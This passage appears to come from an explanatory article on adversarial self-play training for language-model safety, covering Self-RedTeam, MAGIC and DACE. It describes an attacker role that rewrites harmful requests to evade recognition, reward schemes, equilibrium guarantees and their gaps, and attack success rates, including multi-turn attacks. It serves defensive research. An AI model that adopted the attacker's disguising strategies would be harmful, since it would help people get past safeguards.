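2. It rewrites the request. A harmful one should become harder to recognise, and a harmless one should look suspicious but stay harmless.
3. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and replies.
4. A separate judge model decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the defender refused.
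5. The model learns from the rewards of both roles.

The defender gains h for a safe reply and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains f for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses f for doing the opposite. The attacker receives the same amounts with the signs reversed. Without the harmless prompts, the defender could win by refusing everything. Each role also gets a reward for keeping to a set format, and the attacker gets a further reward for preserving the original intent. Each role writes reasoning that the other doesn't see.

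Other researchers have varied the design. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also uses one model for both roles, but its judge scores harm from 1 to 5. The paper presents the zero-sum form of the game as a way to stabilise training, although learners in zero-sum games can cycle, as in matching pennies. *MAGIC* (2026) gives the attacker and defender separate policies and has them move in turn.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

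Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe response to every prompt. They assume that an unsafe response scores −1, that every safe response scores at least 0 and that refusing counts as safe. Suppose the defender's response to some prompt were unsafe. An attacker could send only that prompt, so the defender would score at most −1 at equilibrium. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing every prompt, so it would not be playing a best response, as a Nash equilibrium requires.

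The proof works if the defender always gives the same response to the same prompt, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose the attacker always sends a prompt for which the best reply is a refusal, worth 0. Suppose also that the defender would answer some other prompt with an excellent safe reply, worth +1, half the time and an unsafe one, worth −1, the other half. Switching to that prompt wouldn't help the attacker, because the average there is also 0, and the defender has nothing to gain from improving a reply it never gives. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the defender would be unsafe half the time on the unused prompt.

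*MAGIC* closes this gap by using a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Any chance of an unsafe reply would then lower the defender's score. But this is a much stronger requirement, and training gives the defender practice only on the prompts it receives.

The actual rewards of Self-RedTeam fit the theorem only if h is larger than f, because a harmful reply to a prompt that the judge labels harmless earns −h + f, which must be negative. The theorem also defines safety by the judge's verdict and covers one prompt and one reply, not a conversation. Liu, Jiang and colleagues state that it describes an equilibrium and doesn't show that training reaches one.

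### Measured gains and attacks over a conversation

Training against a changing attacker helps in practice. On one collection of disguised harmful prompts, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters gave harmful replies 74.2% of the time. Training on fixed attacks reduced this to 50.5%, and Self-RedTeam, which uses a changing attacker, reduced it to 37.2%. The largest relative reductions that Liu, Jiang and colleagues report, around 95%, were on plain harmful requests, which the models already handled well. For example, a Llama model's rate of harmful replies fell from 6.3% to 0.3%.

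Yu and colleagues found that in this kind of training, the attacker settles on a few successful attacks and the defender loses its resistance to older ones. In one test, halfway through training, *MAGIC*'s attacker succeeded 44% of the time against four unfamiliar models. By the end, it succeeded only 14% of the time, less often than an untrained attacker.

The DACE system sorts attacks into 120 categories and rewards the attacker for using neglected ones. It also stores successful attacks so the defender can practise against them. If a stored attack has succeeded s times, including the success that got it stored, and failed n times, DACE estimates its chance of succeeding again as (1 + s)/(2 + s + n), with older results counting for less. A newly stored attack therefore starts at 2/3. DACE usually replays attacks with high estimates, but sometimes picks ones it has rarely tried. This resembles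 prioritised fictitious self-play.

The table compares three systems on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The figures are the percentages of attacks that succeeded.

| Training | Prepared prompts | Repeated rewording | Learned strategies | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1 | 44.4 | 75.0 | 94.9 |
| Self-RedTeam | 44.2 | 31.9 | 66.9 | 89.9 |
| *MAGIC* | 19.8 | 25.3 | 54.7 | 85.4 |
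| DACE | 6.8 | 17.8 | 42.8 | 79.1 |

DACE reduced the success rate of prepared prompts by 90%, but reduced that of attacks over a conversation by only 17%. The results for prepared prompts may overstate DACE's robustness, because the judge that scored them also supplied its training reward. The conversation test is also demanding, since an attack counts as successful if any of ten strategies works. Counted separately, the strategies succeeded 50.7% of the time against the original model and 37.5% against DACE. All three systems trained on single messages, so their defenders had not encountered conversation attacks in training.

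During training, DACE's defender lost to its current attacker only 1.6% to 3.4% of the time. A developer relying on that figure alone would have badly underestimated the risk from other attackers, as happened with the league agents in Street Fighter. The attackers in the table are ready-made methods that adapt their messages to the target. The stricter test used in Go would be to freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it, treating each whole conversation as a game.
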